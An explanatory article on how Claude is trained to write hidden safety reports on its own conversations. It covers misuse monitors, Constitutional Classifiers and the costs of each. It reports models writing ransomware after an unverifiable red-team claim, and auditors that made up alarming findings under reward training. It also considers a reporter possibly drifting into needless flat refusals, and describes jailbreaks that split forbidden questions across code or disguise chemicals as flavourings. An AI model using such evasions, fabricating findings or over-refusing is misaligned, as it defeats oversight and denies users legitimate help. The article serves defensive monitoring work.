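# Claude self-assessment: misuse detection by the model that gave the answer

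## How AI companies look for misuse, and what Anthropic added

In self-assessment, Anthropic's language model Claude reports on the safety of a conversation it has just taken part in. After each response, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction that the user does not see, and Claude answers it with a compact report. In the report, Claude judges whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should review it. The report also records whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) introduced the method publicly on 16 October 2026, about four months after Anthropic began using it.

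Misuse here means a person using a model for a harmful purpose, such as breaking into a network, running a scam or building a weapon. It does not include harmful conduct that a model starts by itself. People who misuse a model often have good reason to hide their intentions.

### Misuse in practice

In late 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a cyber espionage campaign. Suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model carried out most of the operation on its own.

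Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report dated 10 September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its investigators found that within a year the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread well beyond states, to every class of actor they looked at, including lone hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. The methods spread partly because anyone can now download an agent framework that automates the steps of an attack. In most of the cyber operations, AI agents did the scouting, the break-in and the theft, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

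One group of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. An affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The same operators then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In an operation like this, the model receives a long series of technical requests, many of which a legitimate engineer might also send.

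It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Anthropic describes the ones in its report as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that the company gives no broader figures for how much misuse it detects. One partial count comes from Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber rules in its Usage Policy, the published rules on what people may do with Claude. But a count of bans leaves out any misuse that the detectors missed.

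### The layers already in place

AI companies use several defences against misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a series of them, beginning with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as help with malicious code or fraud. Refusal training requires no extra computation when the model is used, but it fails against some jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse.

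So companies place other detectors around the model. A prompted classifier is a separate language model that receives the rules and a conversation to label. A policy team can change what it looks for by rewriting the instructions, but it is expensive to run because it has to process the instructions and the whole conversation before it can give an answer. A company can instead fine-tune a classifier, which means training a model, often a small one, for the labelling task alone. Anthropic uses both kinds and runs several at once, each for a specific type of harm. Together they process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models handle text, so even a small cost per token adds up.

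Strong general models are good at detecting misuse with little preparation. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a benchmark of supervision products on the market, which performed poorly. A frontier language model that was simply asked to monitor the inputs did significantly better. The paper also warns that models will often answer questions they flag as harmful. This matters for self-assessment because a model that has just given a bad answer may still be able to label the exchange correctly.

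A probe is a detector that needs much less computation. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the activations already exist, it needs no second language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for Gemma 3, an open family of models from Google. A probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion. However, the probe returns only a score, and that score concerns only the kind of harm its training examples covered.

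A company can act on a detector's output during a conversation or after it. Real-time blocking stops a response before or while the user receives it. Anthropic also uses a milder method called response steering, which adds instructions that change how Claude responds when a classifier detects a likely request for spam or malware. Offline monitoring reviews conversations afterwards and can find patterns that no single exchange reveals. In one such technique, hierarchical summarisation, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence operation whose separate messages look harmless.

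In the last stage, human investigators compare an account's activity with typical use, check it against outside reports, and watch social media and hacker forums for signs of abuse. Depending on what they find, Anthropic may warn the account holder or close the account.

### Recall and false alarms

Judging any of these detectors requires both its recall, the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags. Suppose a system handles 100,000 conversations in a day, 100 of them harmful. A detector that flags 80 of the harmful conversations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 80 of its 1,079 flags, about 7%, point to real harm. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more harm but also flag more innocent users.

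In practice, nobody knows exactly which conversations are harmful, so developers have to use reference labels, often from a stronger model. Recall measures agreement with those labels.

How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens next. A blocking system refuses someone who did nothing wrong, while offline monitoring takes some of a reviewer's time, or less if software sorts the flagged items first.

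### Constitutional Classifiers and their cheaper successor

The best-documented example of separate blocking classifiers comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes classifiers meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. The work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples from the list, and the researchers made more by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.

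They trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's input. The other reads the output token by token and estimates how likely the full response is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the response off.

The researchers invited 405 people to break a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This robustness came with too many refusals, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version and tested it automatically. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.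 Anthropic has since acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues describe further attacks that exposed a weakness in the design. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to put it together. Others had the model refer to dangerous chemicals by the names of food flavourings, so that the output looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the input. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which judges the output together with the input. It was more robust but used 50% more compute.

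They then reduced the compute required in two steps. First they put a small classifier in front, so that the more compute-intensive one had to examine only about a tenth of the traffic. Then they replaced the small classifier with a probe on the protected model's activations. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system uses the two scores together to determine whether to block.

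| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the solid result. Anthropic puts the new system's extra computation at about 1%, against 23.7% for the original. The robustness figures for the three newer systems rest on two, five and one discovered vulnerabilities respectively, so their ranking could easily be due to chance. The drop in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the "last generation" system in their own comparison was already at 0.073%.

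A second detector helps most when it fails on different conversations from the first. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Using the probe and classifier together also let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

OpenAI's systems have a similar design. Cunningham and colleagues report that a fast filter first identifies topics such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute runs only when the topic is sensitive. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

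These methods work best for dangers the company can describe in advance. Someone has to decide that a danger such as chemical weapons matters, write the rules and generate the examples. The September threat report covers seven areas of harm, including surveillance, influence operations, conventional weapons and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities. Building and maintaining a dedicated classifier for each area is slow, and none will be designed to detect a kind of misuse that no one has thought of yet.

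### The announcement of October 2026

Self-assessment is Anthropic's attempt to fill this gap with the model already in the conversation. The post describing it, on the Anthropic Safeguards Blog, has nine authors, with Yiming Zhang and Chen Xia named first. Two of the others, Bobby Chen and Andy Dau, had also worked on Constitutional Classifiers++. The authors place the method in a line of earlier research on language models that monitor their own behaviour.

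Self-assessment combines two existing ideas. Prompted classifiers had shown that a capable model can apply a written policy to a conversation, and probes had shown the value of reusing computation that the model has already done. Researchers at Anthropic had pursued the second idea in earlier work, after finding that using one of the company's small models as a filter for a larger one raised running costs by about 25%. In self-assessment, the model that wrote the response also labels the conversation in words, while the results of its earlier processing are still in memory.

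Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. They present it as an addition to the company's other defences, not a replacement for them. In their main result, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considers potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate.

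That figure, the best-known accuracy figure for self-assessment, comes from Claude Fable 5, a model that hardly features in Anthropic's published misuse cases. Anthropic issues its most capable models under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are best understood as one underlying model with different safeguards, although Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says only that the next version, Fable 5.1, is a "Mythos-class" model. Apart from one case of distillation that involved these models, every operation in the September threat report ran on the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

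The method drew wider notice about two weeks after publication, when Anthropic posted about it on the social network X. O'Shei (2026) responded on 30 October in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. The same day, the Chinese news site ifeng published *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (凤凰网, 2026). Its headline means roughly "Every chat must secretly pass review!" and goes on to describe Claude as watching its users around the clock.

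Nobody can review a conversation afterwards unless someone has kept it, and Anthropic does not store conversations for some business customers, under an arrangement called zero data retention. In September, the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers, a system that keeps the data in cloud storage they control. It entered public beta in late November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes its purpose as helping these customers spot misuse spread across many requests.

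## What happens after each response, and what it costs

### One cycle

A hidden instruction follows each response. Zhang and colleagues give "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation" as an example of its wording. Claude answers with its report, which the system stores for later analysis. Neither the instruction nor the report becomes part of the later conversation, according to the 30 October article on ifeng (凤凰网). When the user writes again, Claude continues from its last visible response, and the cycle repeats.

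A conversation with ten responses therefore produces ten reports. Each covers the conversation up to that point, and Claude writes it without access to the earlier ones. If Claude wrongly describes the conversation as harmless in the first report, the second does not build on that mistake. Claude also cannot quote an earlier report to a user who asks for it, because that text is no longer in the conversation.

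凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！* (31 October 2026) reports that self-assessment runs by default on Fable 5 and every Claude model released since, and that only customers with a zero data retention agreement are exempt.

### What the report contains

A full report has five fields. An invented example shows how they work. Suppose a user asks Claude for a polite text message in which a bank tells a customer about an unusual payment, and Claude writes one. The user asks for a Spanish version and gets that too. Then the user wants a link in the message, a line telling the recipient to enter a login code within ten minutes, and several rewordings that spam filters will not recognise. Claude complies again. After the first response, a good report would call the conversation harmless, since banks send such messages every day. After the third, the report might look like this:

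| Field | Content in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Potentially harmful request? | Yes |
| Kind of harm | Fraud, subtype phishing |
| Priority score for human review | 8 |
| Did Claude refuse? | No |
| Explanation | The user wanted fake bank messages that collect login codes and get past spam filters. |

The first field covers potentially harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues give requests that may violate the Usage Policy only as an example, so Claude can also flag something that no written rule mentions. The second field seems to have two levels, because 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic grades the category and the subcategory separately in training. The priority score goes up to 10, and Anthropic treats scores of 7 or higher as high priority.

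Anthropic has published two sample reports, which 凤凰网 describes. In one, a user says the work is for a company's red-team exercise, an authorised mock attack, and asks for a Python script that encrypts a folder. Claude writes it. The user then asks for a version that deletes the original files, leaves a ransom note and spreads to other computers on the network, and Claude writes that too. The hidden instruction follows as the fifth message, and Claude answers with one line of JSON, a standard format for labelled data. In it, Claude classifies the conversation as ransomware, records that it did not refuse, and assigns the top priority score of 10.

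In the other sample, Claude refused the request and still filed a report, with a score of 5. A refusal removes most of the immediate danger, but it doesn't make the request innocent, and the person may reword it and try again. The refusal field lets a reviewer separate failed attempts from cases in which Claude helped.

Anthropic can also add information about a particular customer to the instruction. 凤凰网 describes a note that the user has permission to look for vulnerabilities in a certain open-source system. Claude then does not flag work on that system but still flags attacks on other targets.

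### How a full report fits into 10 tokens

凤凰网 says a report is about 10 tokens long, which seems impossible. The explanation alone in the invented example is longer than that, and the whole report, with its field names and punctuation, would take roughly 60 tokens.

In the 31 October article, 凤凰网 calls the 10 tokens an average, so some reports could be longer. Most conversations are harmless, and for those a short marker meaning "nothing to flag" would be enough, with no category, score or explanation. If 98 reports out of 100 take 9 tokens each and the other two take 60, the average is (98 × 9 + 2 × 60) / 100, or about 10. This is an inference, but it is hard to see how else a one-sentence explanation could fit.

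If this is right, Claude writes explanations only for the conversations it flags. A reviewer can then start from a sentence on why Claude raised an alarm, but an engineer investigating a fraud it missed has only the marker.

### The KV cache

Short reports keep the cost down, but most of the saving comes from the KV cache, which stores intermediate results the model has already calculated. Lockwood (2026), in *What are KV caches really?*, complains that simplified explanations make KV caching sound more useful than it is. The details of how caching works matter here too, because they determine who can use the cache and when.

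Claude writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, handle this dependence with an operation called attention. In each layer, the model calculates three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more weight the model gives to that token's value. In the sentence "Maria lent Tom her car, and he crashed it", the query for "it" might match the key for "car" especially well, so the model would use information about the car in processing "it".

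In symbols, if q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of a key, the weight of token i is

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

and the result of the operation is the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.

In these models, each token attends only to itself and the text before it, so adding a sentence to the end of a conversation doesn't change the earlier tokens' keys and values. The model can compute these once and store them in the key-value (KV) cache. It can discard old queries because it needs only the query of the current token.

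Lockwood divides answering a question into two steps, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the input and fills the cache, which accounts for the short wait before a chatbot starts to answer. During decode, it writes the answer. According to an August article on Anthropic's advice for saving tokens, 凤凰网's *全球程序员都在给Anthropic白送钱！官方终于看不下去了* (2026), the model handles all the input tokens in parallel during prefill but runs once for every token it writes during decode, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. The article gives this as the reason Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token.

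A system can reuse a cache only if the text so far is identical from the first token on, the model is the same, and the cache is still in memory. A change near the beginning alters the keys and values of everything after it, and another model would calculate different numbers from the same words. 凤凰网, relaying Anthropic's advice to programmers, says that switching models mid-session makes the cache useless, so the new model has to process the entire history again at full price. Asking Claude to compress a long conversation into a summary costs a tenth of the normal price while the conversation is cached, and the full price once the cache has expired.

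Self-assessment meets all of these conditions. The instruction comes at the end, so the earlier text doesn't change. The same Claude model writes both the response and the report, and it starts the report while the cache is still available. Afterwards the system can discard the keys and values of the two hidden messages and keep the rest for the user's next turn.

### The arithmetic

凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, measured on real traffic. As an illustration, suppose a conversation has reached 20,000 tokens, 2,000 of them new in the latest turn (the user's message, any attached files and Claude's reply). If the hidden instruction and its formatting take 30 tokens and the report takes 10, Claude processes 40 tokens on top of the 2,000, which is 2%.

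A prompted classifier of the same size as Claude starts with an empty cache, so it has to process the 20,000 tokens of conversation and perhaps 5,000 tokens of rules before it can answer. That makes 25,000 tokens, 625 times as many as self-assessment requires.

This comparison favors self-assessment too much, because a classifier can use a cache too. If the rules come first in its input, the system can process them once and reuse the result for every conversation. It can also keep the classifier's keys and values from one turn to the next, so it processes only the 2,000 new tokens each time. Companies also often choose classifiers much smaller than the model they protect, and the cost per token falls roughly in proportion to size. The next table applies these savings to the same turn, leaving out the few tokens that a classifier writes as its answer.

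| Method | New tokens processed | Cost as a share of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier as large as Claude, no cache | 25,000 | 1,250% |
| Classifier as large as Claude, own cache | 2,000 | 100% |
| Classifier one-twentieth the size, no cache | 25,000 | 63% |
| Classifier one-twentieth the size, own cache | 2,000 | 5% |
| Self-assessment | 40 | 2% |

Self-assessment therefore saves little compared with a small classifier that has a good cache. A classifier one-fiftieth the size of Claude would cost the same, and an even smaller one would cost less. The first version of Anthropic's own blocking classifiers cost nearly a quarter as much as running the model, and the latest costs about 1% as much. The saving is very large only if the company wants a judge as capable as Claude. A separate judge of that size would at least double the cost of each turn, which few companies would pay for on all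 their traffic.

The cache accounts for only part of this saving. If Anthropic added the 5,000 tokens of rules to the hidden instruction each time, Claude would process 5,040 new tokens, or about 250% of the turn. Putting the rules at the start of every conversation would let the system cache them, but Claude would then see them while answering the user, which could change its answers. Anthropic avoids both problems by training Claude on the rules in advance, so a short instruction is enough.

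The percentage also depends on the length of the turn. A quick question with a one-line answer might total 100 new tokens, so a 40-token instruction would add 40%. If the real instruction is about as long as in this example, an average below 2% implies that most tokens on Anthropic's systems belong to long turns. That is plausible, because Claude often reasons at length before it answers, and when it works as an agent it also processes files and the output of other programs.

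### Long agent sessions

The difference between the methods grows when Claude works as an agent, because an agent takes many steps without human input. At each step, the model issues a command, receives the result and continues with a longer text. Diogo (2026) points out in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* that the model goes back over all the earlier text at every step, so the total number of tokens it handles grows with the square of the session's length. The cache makes this affordable. Diogo estimates that handling the old text again costs the provider almost nothing, although it makes up the largest part of what developers pay.

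In a session of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, Claude processes 100,000 new tokens in all if it uses a cache. A separate classifier that checks the session after every step without a cache would process 2,000 tokens of conversation the first time, 4,000 the second and 100,000 the last, which adds up to 2.55 million. Its rules add another 250,000. The 50 self-assessments total 2,000 tokens.

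A company could instead run the classifier once, at the end, on 105,000 tokens. But it would then learn nothing until the agent had finished, and an agent breaking into a network can do a lot of damage in 50 steps. Checking every tenth step would be a compromise. The classifier would read 300,000 tokens of conversation plus 25,000 of rules, which is still more than three times the number of new tokens in the session.

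### What a token count leaves out

A token near the end of a long conversation takes more computation than one at the start, which a simple token count ignores. When Claude writes a report on 20,000 tokens of text, it compares each of the 40 new tokens with all 20,000 stored keys, or about 800,000 comparisons in each attention operation. A classifier without a cache, working through 25,000 tokens from the beginning, makes about 312 million. By this measure, self-assessment does about 390 times less work than the classifier, compared with 625 times less by token count. Its work relative to the turn hardly changes, because the turn's 2,000 tokens are also near the end of the conversation and need almost as many comparisons each.

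Writing is also slower than reading. Claude can process the 30 tokens of the instruction in a single run, but it needs about one run for each of the 10 tokens of the report. If we use Anthropic's prices to allow for this and count each output token as five input tokens, the report and instruction together count as 80. A turn with 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens counts as 4,000, so the share is again 2%. The share would be higher in a turn that is mostly input, such as a long document with a brief summary. Prices are only a rough guide to real costs, since a company sets them partly for commercial reasons.

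The cache takes up memory on expensive chips. Anthropic does not publish the design of its models, but a hypothetical model with 80 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value in each layer, at two bytes per number, needs about 330 kilobytes per token. A 20,000-token conversation would then take 6.6 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of it for each token of the report, and the memory can't be used for other users until Claude finishes. A ten-token report takes very little time, and a provider often keeps the cache anyway in case the user writes again, so the added cost is probably small. The added cost would be larger for one-off requests, where the system could otherwise free the memory immediately.

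The reported figure of under 2% still holds after these corrections, because it was measured in production, where Claude attends to all the stored text. But it measures computation, and the same method could be a greater burden for a company that is short of memory rather than processing power.

### Other ways to reuse the model

Before Anthropic had a model label its own work, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Guard*, trained language models to end every response with a tag marking it as harmful or harmless. In training, the model first learns to tell harmful text from harmless text, and then learns to apply that judgement to its own answers. When the model is in use, a simple filter checks the tag. If the response is tagged harmless, the filter removes the tag and passes on the text. Otherwise the user gets a standard refusal.

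A tag uses even less compute than a self-assessment report, since it is only a few tokens long and needs no instruction. But the tag comes last, so the system has to hold back the whole response until the model has finished it, whereas most chatbots show their answers word by word. Anthropic avoids this delay by letting the response go out first, but this also lets harmful responses out. The tag also contains much less information than a report. The system can use it to stop an answer, but it doesn't give a reviewer the kind of harm, a priority or a reason.

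The idea of reusing the cache for monitoring also predates Anthropic's method. Greenblatt (2025) proposed it on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

*Prefix Probing* (December 2025) takes the saving further by not having the model write anything. It uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The method takes some typical openings of a helpful answer, such as "Sure, here is", and some typical openings of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but". It then compares how likely the model considers each kind to be as the reply to the user's request. In simplified form, the score is

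score = log P(refusing opening | request) − log P(agreeing opening | request)

If the model gives the refusing opening a probability of 0.5 and the agreeing one 0.05, the score is log 10, or about 2.3, which suggests a harmful request. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.6, the score is about −3.4, which suggests a harmless one. The developer chooses a threshold between these scores, and an automatic search looks for the openings that best separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

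The request is already in the cache, so the model has to process only the few tokens of the openings, which it can do in parallel. The check takes about as long as producing the first token of an ordinary answer. It avoids the slow part of self-assessment, the ten or so separate runs for the report, and gives a result before the user receives anything.

In exchange, the developer gets a single number that depends on how inclined the model is to refuse. A jailbreak that works on the model will tend to lower this number too, so the check may fail when it is most needed. In self-assessment, Claude judges the conversation as a separate task after it has answered, so it can flag misuse even when it didn't refuse. In Anthropic's ransomware example, Claude had supplied everything the user asked for and still gave the conversation the highest possible priority.

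## How Claude is trained to write the report

The hidden instruction is only a dozen or so tokens long, according to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.5测试曝光，Claude每次回答后，还会执行一条你看不到的指令* (2026), so Anthropic teaches Claude the rules beforehand, in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, Claude learns to reproduce example reports. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reports and gets a score for each.

### The teacher and its examples

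The example reports come from Claude Mythos Preview, which 凤凰网 describes as a more capable internal model. Anthropic puts all its internal safety policies into this teacher model's prompt and has it label conversations. Claude then learns to produce the same labels from the same conversations with only the short instruction at the end. The teacher is in effect a large prompted classifier, which is expensive to run, but Anthropic runs it during training rather than on every conversation afterwards. Researchers call this method context distillation, in which the student model learns to behave as if it had the teacher's prompt.

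Many of the conversations are synthetic. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system went through the rules one by one and generated more than a thousand pairs, each with a violation and a harmless request that is easy to mistake for one. In one pair, the violation is a user's request to scan the servers on a hospital's internal network, and the harmless request is from a student revising for an exam who asks how a vulnerability works. Some examples are in other languages or hide the request in scrambled text.

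Without the harmless half of each pair, Claude could get good marks by flagging every mention of hacking. Rosu and Wang (2026) dealt with the same problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They had to include models that had none, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms. In their best configuration, such models made up half of each training batch.

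But real traffic has a much smaller share of harmful conversations than a half-and-half mix. Suppose a conversation contains a clue that is 20 times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. If half of all conversations are harmful, the chance that this one is harmful is 20/21, or 95%. If one in a thousand is harmful, the chance is about 2%. A model trained on the half-and-half mix will therefore flag far too many conversations, unless its developers also train it on plenty of ordinary ones or raise the threshold for flagging afterwards. 凤凰网 gives no figure for how much ordinary conversation went into the mix.

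In many of the training conversations, Claude carries out the harmful request. If Claude refused every harmful request in the data, it could learn to treat the refusal itself as the sign of harm. It would then miss the conversations in which refusal training had failed, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

### The loss and the mask

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the teacher's report becomes more probable. Let x be the conversation together with the hidden instruction, and y₁ to yₙ the tokens of the teacher's report. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is then

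L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the report. For a harmless conversation, 凤凰网 gives the report as `"flagged": false`. For a harmful one, the teacher's report has "true" in that place. If Claude gives "true" a probability of only 0.2 there, this token adds −log 0.2, or about 1.6, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds about 0.1.

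The user's messages and Claude's answer are part of x. Claude reads them, but according to 凤凰网, Anthropic masks them, so they add nothing to the loss. Suppose a conversation has 300 tokens from the user, 1,500 tokens of working ransomware from Claude and a 60-token report. Without the mask, the loss would cover all 1,860 tokens, of which about 80% are ransomware and only 3% are the report. Each such example would train Claude to supply malicious code on request, which is the opposite of refusal training, and to imitate the people who ask for it.

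A second stage is useful because this loss has three weaknesses. It gives every token the same weight, so the token that decides the flag counts no more than any of the 25 or so tokens in the explanation. It also treats all wrong numbers alike. If the teacher's priority score is 8, the loss depends only on the probability Claude gives to 8, not on whether the rest goes to 7 or to 1. Finally, during this stage Claude always continues the teacher's text, whereas in use it continues its own, including any mistake it has just made.

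### Six scores

In reinforcement learning, Claude writes whole reports in a simulated environment and earns points for them. 凤凰网 lists six scoring criteria: whether the format is valid, whether the flag, category, and subcategory are correct, whether the report records a refusal correctly, and how close the priority score is to the teacher's.

凤凰网 gives no weights for these items. In this invented example, each is worth one point, and the conversation is the one in which Claude wrote fake bank messages that collect login codes.

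| Item | Teacher's label | Claude's report | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Valid | Valid | 1 |
| Flag | Harmful | Harmful | 1 |
| Category | Fraud | Fraud | 1 |
| Subcategory | Phishing | Investment scam | 0 |
| Refusal | No | No | 1 |
| Priority score | 8 | 5 | 0.7 |

The last item uses the formula 1 − |5 − 8|/10, which is also invented. The report gets 4.7 points out of 6.

Whether 4.7 is a good score depends on Claude's other attempts. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model write several reports on the same conversation, then makes those that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose Claude writes three more reports. One agrees with the teacher on everything and gets 6 points. Another contains only `"flagged": false` and gets 1 point, for the format. The last lacks a closing bracket, so the software can't read it, and it gets 0.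 The average of the four is about 2.9, so training makes the 4.7-point report more likely, even though its subcategory is wrong. If the other three attempts are all perfect later in training, the average is about 5.7 and the same report becomes less likely.

The weights on false alarms and misses determine how sure Claude should be before it flags a conversation. If a false alarm loses as many points as a miss, Claude scores highest by flagging every conversation that is more likely harmful than not. If the penalty for a false alarm is four times as large, Claude should flag only when the probability of harm is above 80%. The choice of weights is probably the most important part of the reward for users who aren't misusing Claude.

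A less obvious problem is that a middling priority score can mean either moderate harm or possible severe harm that Claude was unsure about. Suppose Claude thinks there is a 60% chance the teacher would give a conversation a 3 and a 40% chance it would give a 9. If the penalty grows in proportion to the distance from the teacher's score, Claude does best by answering 3. If it grows with the square of the distance, the best answer is the average, 5.4, which rounds to 5. Both answers are below 7, where Anthropic's high-priority range begins, despite the 40% chance of a 9.

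None of the six items covers the explanation. Claude learns to write it from the teacher's examples, but reinforcement learning doesn't penalize a false explanation as long as the other fields are right. If Claude writes the fields in the order Zhang and colleagues list them, the explanation comes last, after the flag and the score, so it can't have influenced either. It can still help a reviewer find the relevant part of a conversation, but it is weak evidence of how Claude reached its verdict.

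Rewarding a model for finding harm can also teach it to invent harm. Rosu and Wang first rewarded their auditor for how concerning its findings were, then tried a pass-or-fail reward for investigating models with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They got more robust results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. Anthropic instead takes points from Claude when it reports a threat in a conversation the teacher has labelled harmless, which works only if the label is right.

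### Errors that Claude inherits

Claude does not learn every mistake the teacher makes. Suppose the teacher mislabels one phishing conversation in twenty, at random. Claude sees 19 correct labels for each wrong one, and nothing in the conversations predicts which labels will be wrong. It will mostly learn the correct rule, and may apply it more consistently than the teacher.

A systematic mistake is much worse. If the teacher never recognises a certain scam, perhaps because it depends on slang from a country that is rare in the training data, it labels every example of that scam "harmless", and Claude learns this as firmly as it learns anything else. 凤凰网 lists this among the method's limits, noting that the student has the same blind spots as the teacher. Both are Claude models, so they may well have shared some blind spots before the training began. The standard test of accuracy also compares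 Claude with a stronger classifier, so it won't reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifier both make.

Training could even remove an ability Claude already had. If Claude recognises the scam and flags it, it disagrees with the teacher and loses points. This will happen rarely while the teacher is clearly the better judge. But Anthropic runs self-assessment on each new model, and a model that becomes a better judge than its teacher will lose points for some of what it understands better. The obvious remedy is to replace the teacher regularly.

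The rules may be wrong as well. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from inside and outside experts, to describe harmless uses in detail and exempt them. A teacher model with the broad rules in its prompt would have flagged those harmless uses, and Claude would have learned to flag them too.

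Such a mistake is harder to correct once the rules are in the weights, because editing a prompt is no longer enough. Anthropic has to relabel the conversations using the teacher and repeat the training. For a narrow exception, adding a note to the hidden instruction works better than revising the rulebook.

When a user says that an attack is part of an authorised exercise, neither Claude nor a teacher that reads only the rules and the conversation can check this, so Claude can't learn from the teacher's labels whether such a claim is true. It can learn how the rules treat the claim and which later requests make it hard to believe, such as the request for a ransom note in Anthropic's ransomware sample.

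### Whether the training changes Claude's answers

Claude uses the same weights to write its answers and its reports, so training on one can affect the other. The mask prevents the most direct effect, since training doesn't reward Claude for reproducing a harmful answer, but training on reports can still affect the answers indirectly. While writing a report, Claude attends to the keys and values of the whole conversation, and training can reduce the loss by changing the weights that produce them. Claude uses those same weights to read the next user's request.

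Training Claude to report misuse could make it more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model that has learned to recognise phishing after answering may also start to recognise it earlier and refuse more often, and some of those extra refusals would be mistakes. But during training Claude also reads many conversations in which an assistant does what a criminal asks, which could make it more willing to comply. The supervised stage trains Claude to judge the harmful answers in these conversations and doesn't reward it for writing them. 凤凰网 concludes that Anthropic has taught Claude to help users with a smile and then inform on them, but the article's own description of the masking contradicts the claim that Claude was taught to help.

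Reinforcement learning is harder to be sure about, because much depends on who writes the answers in the simulated environment. If the conversations are fixed in advance, Claude can earn points only through its reports. If Claude also writes the answers, and the training gives credit for everything it wrote, it can also earn points by giving answers that are easy to label. A flat refusal is easier to record correctly than a partial answer with warnings, so Claude might drift towards flat refusals. Anthropic could prevent this by masking the answers here too, but 凤凰网 mentions the mask only for the supervised stage.

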